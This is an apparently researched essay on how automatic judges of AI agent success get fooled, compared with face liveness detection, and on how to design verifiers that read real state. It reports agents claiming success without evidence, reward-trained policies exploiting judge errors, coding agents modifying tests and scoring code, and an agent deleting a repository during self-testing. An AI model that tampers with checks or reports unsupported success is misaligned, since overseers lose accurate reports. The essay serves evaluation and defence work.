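A 2026 study found that judges accept more failures when the agent's written reasoning claims progress that its screenshots don't show. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, had already described judges that gave more weight to an agent's reasoning than to the page itself. The researchers collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents, had experts label each one, and compared the labels with automatic judges' verdicts.

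The main measure was precision, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded. Precision matters most to someone who wants to train an agent on accepted attempts. The best judge reached 69.8%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had failed.

Precision doesn't determine the false positive rate, however. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate, then

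precision = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If a judge has 69.8% precision and rejects a fifth of real successes, its false positive rate is about 15% when the agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and about 52% when the agent succeeds on 60%. Precision therefore depends on the agent's success rate as well as the judge's accuracy, so a developer can't assume that a precision figure measured with one agent applies to another.

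Lù and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, but newer judges, such as the rubric-based one in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, are meant to mark fewer failures as successes. Lù and colleagues also found that the scripts in common benchmarks tend to miss real successes, so when a judge and a script disagree, the judge isn't always wrong.

### Answers that the agent never looked up

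Many web tasks end in an answer instead of a changed file, and a judge has to decide whether anything supports that answer. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition with certain causes. The only relevant page it had reached was a list of search results on loosely related topics such as diabetes burnout, and the statement appeared nowhere on that page. The answer sounds right, probably because the model had learned something similar in training.

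EVIDENT contains 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed what an agent must see before it can give a reliable answer. If a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests, for instance, the agent must see that the item can serve as a bed and that it suits a small room. The lists don't prescribe a particular product or route through the site. When two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, their requirements matched on 48.

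A judge then gives each attempt t three marks, each 0 or 1. The mark s(t) is 1 if the final answer appears to complete the task, e(t) is 1 if the agent saw the required evidence, and g(t) is 1 if that evidence supports the answer's main claims. The benchmark reports three averages over all tasks:

- task success rate (TSR): the average of s(t)
- evidence success rate (ESR): the average of s(t) · e(t)
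- grounded success rate (GSR): the average of s(t) · e(t) · g(t)

An attempt can only lose credit from one rate to the next. The gap between TSR and ESR is the share of tasks with a convincing answer but without the evidence it needed. The gap between ESR and GSR is the share in which the agent saw the evidence and then claimed more than it showed. In one such case, the agent looked at photos of a recreation area and described a child playing in the sand, which human reviewers couldn't find in them. These are the results, in percent:

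| Agent | TSR, English | ESR, English | GSR, English | TSR, Korean | ESR, Korean | GSR, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1 | 51.4 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Fara-7B | 57.1 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
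| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.3 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

In English, Claude would rank well above GPT-5.4 if the judge read only the final answer, but GPT-5.4 leads by almost 16 points when the judge also checks the evidence. Across both languages, 38% of Claude's apparently successful answers lacked required evidence, compared with 19% for GPT-5.4 and 15% for Gemini. Three annotators reviewed 27 of the Gemini attempts that the judge had classified as apparent successes without the required evidence, and all three found required evidence missing in 25.

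The agents seem to arrive at unsupported answers in different ways. On the Korean tasks, Claude's apparent successes took 12.75 steps on average, and those with the required evidence took 18.02. The ones without it must have averaged about 6 steps, which suggests that Claude often answered without looking for the evidence. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about 28 steps for answers without the evidence, compared with 17 for those with it. Gemini may have searched for a long time, failed to find what it needed, and answered anyway. A developer therefore can't catch these answers just by flagging short attempts.

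An answer from memory can be correct and still get no credit for evidence under EVIDENT, so the gaps are not false positive rates. Nam and colleagues argue that the tasks depend on information such as current prices and availability, which a model has to look up. That is convincing for prices, but less so for what a well-known course teaches. The strict rule suits judging whether the agent did the work, but it probably understates how often the user got a good answer.

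Telling the agent not to rely on its own knowledge had a mixed effect. For Gemini on the English tasks, this instruction lowered TSR from 87.1% to 71.4% and GSR from 55.7% to 48.6%. Adding worked examples lowered them further, to 61.4% and 45.7%. Nam and colleagues conclude that prompts alone aren't enough, and the agent did complete fewer properly supported tasks. But with both the instruction and the examples, the share of apparently successful answers that had full support rose from 64% to 74%, so a user who sees only the answers that pass would be somewhat better off.

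### Taking notes before judging

The EVIDENT judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, works in three steps. It first writes down the visible text and relevant visual details in the screenshots, without deciding whether the agent succeeded. It then matches these notes to the claims in the answer and to the list of required evidence. Finally, it decides whether the notes support the claims and meet the requirements. The agent's own thoughts don't count as evidence unless the same information is visible on the screen.

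To test the notes, the team kept the judge model and the attempts the same and changed only the input. With written notes, the judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of attempts, depending on the length of the attempt. With screenshots, agreement was 58% to 72%. Agreement was higher with notes than with the best screenshot setting by 17 percentage points on attempts of up to 17 steps, 33 points on attempts of 18 to 34 steps, and 21 points on longer ones.

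The notes came from the same screenshots, so in many cases the judge must have had the deciding evidence and failed to use it. One of the screenshot settings used a downsampled version of the attempt, which could have removed details and may explain part of the difference. But judges that received the images in groups of eight did no better. The low figures are also not as bad as they would be for a yes-or-no question, because the labels probably had more than two possible values. I infer this from a separate comparison on 126 attempts, where the note-taking judge agreed with people 91.3% of the time with a κ of 0.864, which implies chance agreement of about 36%.

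Taking notes has its own weakness, because the later steps can't use anything the notes leave out. In one attempt, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes didn't include the relevant details, so the judge couldn't verify a correct claim. Most of the judge's disagreements with people involved tasks like this one, in which the evidence was visual.

### Tracing a false success to its cause

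None of these studies counts all its false successes by cause, but a developer can sort them by changing the judge's input and running it again. The developer can first remove the agent's reasoning and final message. If the verdict changes to failure, the judge had relied on the agent's account over the screen. If the verdict stays the same, the developer can add the evidence that settles the outcome, such as the file's contents or a screenshot with the right window in front. If the verdict then changes, the judge had lacked that evidence. If the original input already included the evidence, the judge overlooked it. A VLM's answers can vary between runs, so each version needs several tries.

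A judge most clearly rewards a depiction of success when it believes the agent's report that the task is done. It often makes the same mistake when evidence is missing, by accepting a picture of the document in place of the file, or an earlier frame in place of the current state. If it accepts an attempt when nothing in the record represents success, it has just guessed badly. Overlooking an error message or an empty cell is a perception error, so written notes or a closer crop may help more than a grounding check.

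The causes can also overlap. In the flight case, the payment form was still on the page after the agent announced that it had paid. A judge that passed this attempt would have relied on the agent's claim and missed the form. Removing the claim might correct the verdict without improving how the judge reads payment pages, so the developer should also test the judge on unfinished payments where the agent wrote nothing.

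## What face liveness detection teaches about telling a thing from its picture

Face recognition had this problem long before robots did. A system that unlocks a phone or a bank account compares the face at the camera with a stored one, and a good photo of the account holder may match about as well as the account holder does. Liveness detection, which the ISO/IEC 30107 standards call presentation attack detection, distinguishes a person who is present from a photo, a video or a mask. Researchers have worked on it for more than twenty years, and government laboratories test commercial products.

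*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common attacks into photos, videos and masks. An attacker can print a photo or show it on a tablet, sometimes with holes cut for the eyes and mouth so that real blinks show through. A replayed video adds movement, and a mask adds the shape of a face. Photos cost almost nothing to make, but a realistic mask usually takes some skill and several pictures from different angles. A system that stops photos may still accept videos, so developers have to test each kind of attack separately.

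### In front of the camera or behind it

In all these attacks, a real camera films a false face. In an injection attack, the attacker instead bypasses the camera and feeds images straight into the software. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a common tool for this, a program that a web browser treats as a camera. The program can deliver a recording or swap someone else's face into live video of the attacker.

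When a camera films a screen, the recording carries traces of the screen. An injected video has no such traces, so a method that depends on them fails to detect it. In the notation used earlier, a presentation attack changes the state s in front of the camera, while an injection attack changes f, the path from the state to the judge's input. The word "sixx" above the turtles was a kind of presentation attack, while the SVG model's tiny canvas was closer to injection.

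### What each defense measures

Texture methods examine the surface. Paper has a grain, and a screen has a grid of pixels that can interfere with the camera's own grid and produce wavy bands called moiré patterns. Pooshideh (2022), in *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection*, found that the most popular hand-designed measure was the local binary pattern. It compares each pixel's brightness g with the brightness of its neighbors, g₀ to g₇, and computes

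code = Σₙ H(gₙ − g) · 2ⁿ,

where H(x) is 1 if x is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The number of times each of the 256 possible codes occurs in the image describes the texture, and a classifier learns which descriptions come from skin. More recent systems learn their own texture features with neural networks. According to Ming, Visani and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras*, texture methods can detect photos, replayed videos and crude masks, but a mask with a skin-like surface may fool them.

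Motion and depth methods rely on a photo being flat and still. A live person blinks, and when the head turns, the nose moves farther across the image than the ears, while the parts of a flat photo move together. Some systems estimate a depth map from ordinary color images and reject a face that comes out flat. Blink detection misses replayed videos and photos with holes for the eyes. Depth estimation can catch photos and videos on a flat screen, but it generally misses masks, which have the shape of a face.

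Skin also changes color slightly with each heartbeat, as the amount of blood in it changes. Software can average the color over a patch of skin in each frame and check whether the average rises and falls at a plausible heart rate. Photos and masks don't have this rhythm, and low-quality videos usually lose it. But a good video of a real person can preserve their pulse, in which case this method accepts the recording.

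Extra sensors give the system new information. Most electronic displays look almost uniformly dark in near-infrared light, so an infrared camera easily exposes a replayed video. A depth sensor measures the shape that other methods have to estimate, and a thermal camera can check for the temperature pattern of a living face. Ming and colleagues say that such sensors generally work better than an ordinary camera, but few phones or laptops have them. Each sensor also misses some attacks. Checking for a dark display doesn't catch a printed photo, and a well-made mask can pass a depth test.

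An attacker can prepare a convincing recording in advance, so some systems use challenge-response, which demands something unpredictable. The system might tell the user to turn left and then look up, or flash a random series of colors on the phone's screen and check whether the face reflects them in the right order. With k colors and n flashes, a recording made beforehand matches by luck with probability 1/kⁿ, which is 1 in 4,096 for four colors and six flashes.

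That calculation assumes the attacker can't respond in real time. A person wearing a mask can turn their head on request. Ming and colleagues say challenges can't detect sophisticated deepfakes. Live face-swapping software can follow the attacker's own movements. Challenges also take time and confuse some genuine users. Developers often combine several methods, but Ming and colleagues knew of no agreed method for handling every type of attack.

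### Counting two kinds of error

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines separate error rates for attacks and for genuine users. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. For a judge of task success, BPCER corresponds to the false negative rate, and APCER corresponds to the false positive rate measured only on failures where something depicted success.

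Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, used these rates to test 82 algorithms from 45 developers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each algorithm received an image and returned a score between −1, for certainly genuine, and +1, for certainly an attack. Let T be the threshold at which the system rejects an image, let b₁ to b_N be the scores of N genuine images, and let p₁ to p_P be the scores of P attacks of type k. With H as before,

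BPCER(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ H(bᵢ − T)

APCERₖ(T) = 1 − (1/P) Σᵢ H(pᵢ − T).

A higher threshold rejects fewer genuine users but accepts more attacks, so neither error rate means much without the other. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to reject 1% of genuine users (the BPCER), then measured the share of attacks it accepted (the APCER). NIST counted a failure to process an image as a rejection, so failures on real faces raised an algorithm's BPCER.

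The table shows APCER at that setting for attacks in which one person impersonates another. For each type of attack, it gives the best result, the tenth best, and the result of idrnd-001, a leading algorithm from the company ID R&D.

| Type of attack | Best | Tenth best | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same images, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
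| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 59% | 42% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |

NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well. All the types are publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them, but many still missed about half of the type 1 and type 4 attacks.

### Why the worst type counts

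The six results for idrnd-001 average 16%. Pooling all 9,352 attack images gives about 25%, because almost half of them were type 7. Neither figure would help a bank whose attackers had learned to use type 7, since they would get past the check 42% of the time. The pooled figure also depends on how many attacks of each type the testers collected, so adding more easy photos would lower it without making the system safer.

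Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, make this argument with a simple formula. If r is the reward for a successful attack, p the chance that the system detects it, c_f the cost of failing and c the cost of making the attack, then the attacker's expected payoff is

u = r(1 − p) − c_f · p − c.

When all attacks are equally hard to make, the attacker's best choice is the one least likely to be detected. The attacker can learn the detection rates by trial and error or from other attackers. A developer should therefore try to raise the lowest detection rate, which means lowering the highest APCER.

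Khodabakhsh and Akhtar acknowledge that attacks differ in cost. A printed photo is far cheaper than a silicone mask, so a system that stops every photo but misses some masks still prevents many attacks. For that reason, a developer should report each attack type separately and use the worst result as the headline figure. Each type also needs enough examples. NIST had 207 silicone mask images, but a type with only five examples could produce a bad figure by chance.

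### Attacks the developer didn't train on

A detector often does much worse on attacks or images unlike those in its training data. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) reports an average of APCER and BPCER of 2.7% on its own data, filmed indoors with 60 people and one model of tablet. Its review of earlier work cites a 2018 method that estimated both depth and pulse. When its developers trained and tested that method on different public collections, its average error was 27.6% on one and 28.4% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method had errors of 8.28% and 14.14% on similar tests. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar list a 2017 texture method with an error of 0.1% on Replay-Attack, one of the same collections. Because these are different methods, the gap between 0.1% and 28.4% isn't a clean measure of the drop, but it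 does show that a good score on familiar data doesn't guarantee a good score on other data.

One likely cause is that these classifiers, like the success classifiers for robots, can rely on incidental clues. Raha and Chae included some of the background around each face because a live person has a normal background, while an attack shows the edge of a sheet of paper or a screen. Their network shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Little grain or moiré can survive at that size, so the network probably depends heavily on broader clues such as the edge.

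NIST tested the algorithms without that clue by zooming in on the photo and screen attacks until the edges and the attacker's hands were out of view. Every algorithm's error rate rose, but by very different amounts. The APCER of idrnd-001 rose only from 0% to 0.5%. Another algorithm, alice-001, also accepted none of the original attacks, but it fell out of the top ten on the zoomed versions, which means it accepted roughly 6% or more. In a separate task, detecting people who were trying to avoid recognition, one algorithm's error rate rose from 8% to 31%. An attacker can hide the edges by holding the photo closer. A robot's judge trained on tablets propped in front of the camera will probably learn to rely on the tablet's frame, so the training data should also include pictures that fill the whole view.

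Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest estimating performance on unknown attacks by removing one type of attack from the training data, training on the rest, and testing on the missing type. The developer repeats this for every type and takes the lowest detection rate as the estimate. This can only be rough, because a new attack may resemble none of the known ones. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best entry detected only 65% of fakes made with unfamiliar techniques.

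They also propose adding a detector trained only on genuine faces, which flags anything unusual. If the ordinary classifier gives an attack probability of p_D and this detector gives p_O, the combined score is 1 − (1 − p_D)(1 − p_O), which is high if either probability is high. This should catch more unfamiliar attacks, but it could also reject more genuine people whose faces are flagged as unusual.

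NIST found some benefit from combining ordinary detectors. Adding the scores of four accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. Video helped many algorithms, but not all. On 79 attacks for which NIST had both a video and a still image, using the video instead of the still cut one algorithm's rate of missed attacks (APCER) from 9% to 3% but raised another's from 1% to 4%.

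### Tests of commercial systems

NIST tested only passive software, which analyzes an image without asking the user to do anything. In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested fifteen passive systems and six active ones, which ask the user to do something. The test used about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, and the benchmark for both error rates was below 3%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that none of the active systems met the benchmark for genuine users. Their BPCER ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, so the worst system rejected more than half of the real people. Two active and two passive systems caught every attack.

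The same test shows why buyers need results for each product and each type of attack. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, one system accepted 88% of attacks with printouts and screens, while the median system accepted 2%. Active systems rejected 20% of genuine users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

DHS's March 2026 results, which covered six active and twelve passive systems, were still very uneven. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the threshold for wrongly accepted attacks (APCER). That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system accepted no attacks but rejected slightly more than the 5% of genuine users allowed. The two rounds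 used different thresholds and possibly different attacks, so they don't show whether the technology improved.

DHS sorts attacks into classes A, B and C, with C the most sophisticated. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system, one of the less successful ones, blocked every class C attack. Since it missed the overall APCER threshold, it must have accepted simpler attacks. Developers therefore can't assume that a system that blocks the most sophisticated attacks will also block simpler ones.

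The setting can matter as much as the product. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with a staff member guiding each person, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of people on all three phones. That number fell to four when an app took the picture automatically, and to one in very dim light. System C rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22.

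Howard and colleagues tested only genuine users, so their results don't show how many more attacks might get through in the dark. They also explain that NIST and DHS keep their test images secret because developers can train on public collections, and a system then does better on those images than it would on new ones. Public benchmarks for judges of robot and computer tasks have the same weakness.

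### Detecting a false camera

The government tests described above covered attacks made in front of a camera. To detect injected video, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested the camera rather than the picture. Their web page requests a new frame height or frame rate, sometimes a strange value such as a height of 11 pixels. It then records what the browser reports, what actually changed, and how long the change took. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one makes the change in software.

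In one pair of sessions on the same type of computer, the real camera took more than fifty times as long as the virtual camera on four of six requests. The virtual camera's maximum resolution was also lower, at 640 by 360 pixels compared with 1920 by 1080. No single measurement was reliable across devices, so the team trained classifiers on all of them. They left out the camera's name, which attackers can change. In 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions, the name didn't reveal which software the attacker had used.

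The full data set also had 30,000 genuine sessions. The classifiers scored above 0.9 on AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session. This is promising, but a bank can't work out from AUC alone how many attacks it would accept at a particular threshold. The mix of devices may also have raised the scores. Chrome on Android accounted for 69% of the genuine sessions and only 33% of the attacks, so a classifier could gain accuracy by learning how Android cameras behave. An attacker who knows about the test could also add delays to a virtual camera.

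Injection needs different defenses, so it also needs different tests. ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks at the sensor, and in 2024 the European standards body CEN published a separate specification for injected data, CEN/TS 18099. The equivalent test for a computer-use agent checks whether the agent can alter the screenshots, logs or settings that reach its judge.

### Faces, drawers and saved files

In both face checks and task judging, the real thing and a picture of it can produce the same image, so depth sensors and challenges can help with both. PointVLA ignored the photo of detergent for the same reason that a depth sensor rejects a printed face. Tests of task judges can also report errors separately for each type of depiction of success, as face liveness tests do for each type of attack.

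The two problems differ most in what counts as genuine. Every genuine face has skin, a pulse and roughly the same shape, and NIST could collect 21,000 genuine images to test against. A judge may receive a new instruction every day, with no pictures of success to learn from, and an object such as a drawer has no vital signs to check. Clues from the picture's medium, such as flatness and moiré patterns, carry over better because they could expose a photo of an open drawer as well as a photo of a face. But they can't help with a computer task, where the real result and a fake one appear on the same screen, and they could mislead a judge if the task was to hang a poster or show a photo on a tablet.

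A liveness check accepts any living person, so a bank needs a separate system to check whose face it is. A grounding check has the same gap, as in the case of the wrong Chrome setting.

The adversaries also differ. A thief chooses to deceive, gets a limited number of tries and may end up in prison. A policy in training can learn to deceive without intending to, because training strengthens whatever scores well. In Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's formula, the penalty for failing, c_f, is large for the thief but usually zero for the policy, because a rejected depiction earns the same reward as a real attempt that fails.

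This makes a small error rate much more dangerous. Suppose a judge accepts a certain kind of depiction 1.7% of the time, the rate at which Paravision's system accepted attacks, and a robot completes the real task once in 200 attempts. The depiction then earns more than three times as much reward per attempt as trying the real task. The judge's errors may also not be random. If it always accepts a picture held at one particular angle, the robot can learn to use that angle, and the error rate for the trained policy could approach 100%. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar set aside attacks designed around a detector's known weaknesses, and they knew of no method that could prove a detector robust to them. Training a policy on a judge's scores can produce such attacks automatically.

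In other ways, the developer of a judge has an easier job than a bank. A robotics lab owns its cameras and can control the lighting, while a bank usually has to rely on the customer's own phone in whatever light there is. The lab can take a minute over each verdict, but the bank has to finish before the customer gives up. A false rejection in the lab wastes an attempt but doesn't lock anyone out of an account. The developer can also often check the result directly by opening the saved file or putting a sensor on the drawer, whereas the bank can't visit each customer to see who is holding the phone.

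## Choose the evidence: reading the state instead of the screen

Designing a judge starts with the task rather than the model. For each requirement of the task, the developer identifies the fact that would show it has been met, then finds the most direct way to read that fact, such as from a file's contents, a database row, or a setting that a program reports on request. A developer who starts from the screenshots will tend to look for what the screenshots can confirm, and may overlook requirements that never appear on screen.

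### A chart in a shared folder

Suppose that the task is "export the March sales chart as a PDF to the shared folder".

| Requirement | Direct reading | What a screenshot leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new file is in the shared folder | List the folder before and after the attempt, from an account the agent doesn't use | Whether the file went to a local folder with the same name, or was already there |
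| The file is a PDF | Open it with a PDF reader | Whether anything but the name says ".pdf" |
| It contains the sales chart | Render its pages and look | Whether the PDF has the chart, the whole sheet or a blank page, since the chart on screen belongs to the spreadsheet |
| The chart shows March, with current figures | Compare its labels and values with the March rows in the workbook | Whether the agent exported it before a last correction |
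| Colleagues can open it | Open it from a second ordinary account | The file's permissions |
| Nothing else changed | Compare hashes of the other files before and after | Everything outside the visible windows |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a different hash means the contents changed. The last two requirements aren't in the instruction, but most people who gave it would assume them.

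Checking the chart may still require a VLM, because many programs export charts as shapes or pixels from which a script can't easily recover the numbers. But the evaluator gives the VLM a page rendered from the actual file instead of whatever window the agent left in front. The agent no longer influences f, the path from the state to the judge's input, so if it put the wrong picture in the PDF, that picture reaches the judge.

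Separate requirements also expose partial failures. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar task: save several open blog articles as PDFs in a certain folder and name each file after its article. When the agent kept only one recent screenshot in its context, it failed all eight attempts because it left Chrome's default file names in place. A judge that was asked only whether the agent had saved the articles as PDFs could easily have marked these attempts as successful.

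It also matters when the evaluator reads the state. After the agent stops, the test software in *OpenComputer* tries to save any open work before it runs the checks. This avoids rejecting work that exists only in memory, but if saving was part of the task, the evaluator has done it for the agent. Reading too early can make the evaluator reject successful work. Suh and colleagues found three successful attempts that their judge had rejected, and in two of them it had read old values from saved files. In one case, the agent had starred an email in Thunderbird, but the program hadn't yet written the star to disk. If a user would have to save the work, the evaluator should read the file before interacting with the program. If the program saves automatically, the evaluator should wait or close the program normally before reading the file.

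### Programs that read the state

A fixed program is the most direct judge, since it reads a value, compares it with the expected one and returns the same answer every time. People wrote such programs for OSWorld, the desktop benchmark described earlier. This takes a lot of work because nearly every task needs its own program.

*OpenComputer* had a coding agent write the programs instead, for 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. Tasks average about seven checks each, which read the state through whichever channel is most reliable for the application, such as a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's scripting interface, an application's database or the saved file. Human annotators graded 120 attempts, and the programs' verdicts matched theirs on 113. The verdicts of a language model with the same checklist matched on 95. That model could choose which screenshots to examine and request more,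 but it couldn't open the files, so much of the difference probably comes from the evidence available to it.

The programs needed debugging to get that far. In 450 trial runs on simple tasks, the team compared each program's verdict with a language model's and found 159 disagreements. It traced 76 of these to errors in the programs and repaired 68. The repairs raised the programs' agreement with human graders from 85.2% to 94.1% on the 120 attempts that people graded. Comparing verdicts can't reveal errors that a program and the language model share.

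One of these errors is easy to repeat. An agent had correctly tagged three photos in darktable, a photo editor. The program looked for the list of tags in one database, but darktable kept it in another. The query failed with a missing-table error. The program counted this as "no tag", so four of the ten checks wrongly failed. Besides pass and fail, a check should be able to return "could not read", and a developer should treat that result as a fault in the check until somebody has looked at it.

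### Checks written by a model and audited by people

Lv and colleagues automated more of the process with a system called VeriGen. One language model proposes a task and writes its check. A second reviews the wording and the logic, and a third carries out actions in a real desktop environment to test whether the goal is reachable and the check responds correctly. The system produced more than 24,000 tasks at about one dollar per accepted task. 94.5% of the checks ran without failing, but a check that runs can still give the wrong answer.

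Expert reviewers therefore examined 160 attempts, ten from each of 16 applications or categories, and agreed with the checks on 82.5%. The checks accepted 11 attempts that the reviewers considered failures and rejected 17 that they considered successes. The error rates follow from the number of failures and successes in each group:

| Source of the task | Failures accepted | False positive rate | Successes rejected | False negative rate |
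|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday desktop programs | 9 of 18 | 50% | 13 of 82 | 16% |
| Scientific programs | 2 of 25 | 8% | 4 of 35 | 11% |
| All | 11 of 43 | 26% | 17 of 117 | 15% |

For everyday programs, the checks agreed with the reviewers on 78% of attempts but accepted half of the failures. With only 18 failures, the true share of failures accepted could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but even 30% is poor for a method that people often treat as ground truth. On operating-system tasks, all ten attempts had succeeded, but the checks rejected four.

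The checks were still useful for training despite these errors. Training with them improved an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld, where separate scripts decided the score. A faulty check can still give correct feedback often enough to teach useful skills. But trusting individual verdicts requires much lower error rates than improving an agent on average.

### A judge that can open the files

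Writing a program for every task is impractical when users can ask for anything. Suh and colleagues instead built a VLM that chooses what to read, and paired it with a second judge that evaluates the screen.

The first judge receives only the task and, for questions, the agent's answer. It breaks the goal into checkable conditions, then uses shell commands, file reads, database queries and screenshots to check each one. It has at most 30 tool calls and 300 seconds. The system blocks a list of commands that change the machine and opens databases read-only. If the machine no longer holds the necessary information, the judge can abstain.

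The second judge works in two stages. A VLM first describes what changed between each pair of consecutive screenshots, without knowing the task or what the agent was trying to do. Suh and colleagues withhold the agent's intention because an observer who knows that the agent meant to save a file may report that it did. Another model then compares these descriptions with the task and the agent's code. For steps that don't change the screen, the first stage is supposed to use the command's output. In practice, the second judge didn't receive the output of scripts and shell commands, which explains its poor results on failures inside scripts.

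An attempt passes only if the second judge accepts it and the first one either accepts it or was not applicable. If the judges make independent errors, with false positive rates α₁ and α₂ and false negative rates β₁ and β₂, the combined rates are

α = α₁α₂ and β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂).

Two judges that each misjudge 30% of successes and 30% of failures would together accept 9% of failures and reject 51% of successes. The real system shows the same pattern. Suh and colleagues compared its verdicts with the benchmarks' own scripts and called an automated procedure reliable if it succeeded in all three runs. Across two benchmarks and two agent models, the judges accepted between 5.6% and 30.7% of unreliable procedures but only 11.4% to 40.1% of reliable ones. These aren't quite error rates for single attempts, because a procedure that fails one run in three counts as unreliable even though a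 judge would be right to accept its other runs.

The paper calls this comparison an ablation, which normally means removing a component to measure its contribution. But it gives no results with either judge removed, so we don't know how much each contributes. In a separate experiment, Suh and colleagues let the judge with file access decide alone because they wanted a more lenient verdict, which suggests that they found the combination too strict. Of the 19 verdicts mentioned earlier, 16 were correct, but all 19 were rejections, so they don't show how often this judge accepts a failure.

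Strictness may be acceptable in training, but it is a poor choice for measuring an agent's success rate, because most successes would go uncounted.

### Evidence chosen by the agent

The agent is often best placed to find proof of its success, so another option is to make it responsible for providing that proof. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents to finish a task and then submit evidence that they had done so. Each piece of evidence is a pair, (aₜ, sₜ₊₁), of an action and the phone's response to it. The agent submits only the numbers of the pairs it chooses, and a program copies those pairs from the log, so the agent can select evidence but can't write it.

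The agent may also take extra steps to create better evidence. For example, the confirmation box disappears after the agent installs a browser extension, but that proves little, so the agent can then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, examines the evidence three times and accepts the attempt if at least two verdicts are positive. It is instructed to assume that nothing happened unless the evidence shows otherwise.

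With this training, the success rate of Qwen3-8B on 138 Android tasks rose from 10.1% to 36.2%, and the agents ended up using an average of about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task. A different model, GLM4, scored these tests from the full trajectories, so the agents hadn't simply learned to get high scores from the judge used in training. But Cai and colleagues don't compare either judge's verdicts with human labels, so the judges' error rates are unknown.

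The weakness is that the agent being judged chooses what the judge sees. Suppose an agent turns Wi-Fi off at step 12 and accidentally turns it back on at step 14. If it submits only step 12, the judge will reach the wrong verdict from authentic evidence. The rule against assumptions keeps the judge from accepting a claim without proof, but it can't reveal contrary evidence that the agent left out. The evaluator should therefore also read the final state, whatever the agent submits. For the exported chart, the agent could point to the file, and the evaluator would open it.

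### Keep the record out of the agent's hands

Whichever option is used, the evaluator should capture the record, and the agent should be unable to edit it. *SmartSnap* follows half of this rule. The record includes the screenshots and logs, the readings of the final state, the folder listing from before the attempt, the expected values and the program that compares them. If the agent can change any of these, it can get a different verdict for the same outcome.

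NIST cites researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who saw coding agents try to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. *OpenComputer* uploads its checking programs to the agent's machine before the attempt begins and runs them there afterward. The paper reports no tampering, but an agent that can open a terminal might find the programs. It would be safer to copy them in after the agent has stopped and lost its access, or to inspect a copy of the disk on another machine.

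The judge should also be unable to edit the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told to test its own work and deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component the task needed, and the agent failed, while the same model succeeded without those instructions. The researchers also tried a separate critic that could run its own checks in the agent's live environment but could not change the result. The agent could then use the critic's findings to make corrections. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised average accuracy across seven models by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the design. When the agent had to check its own work before finishing, the gain was 0.7 to 6.0 points. These figures measure improvement in the work rather than the critic's accuracy, but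 they suggest that an independent critic finds errors the agent misses.

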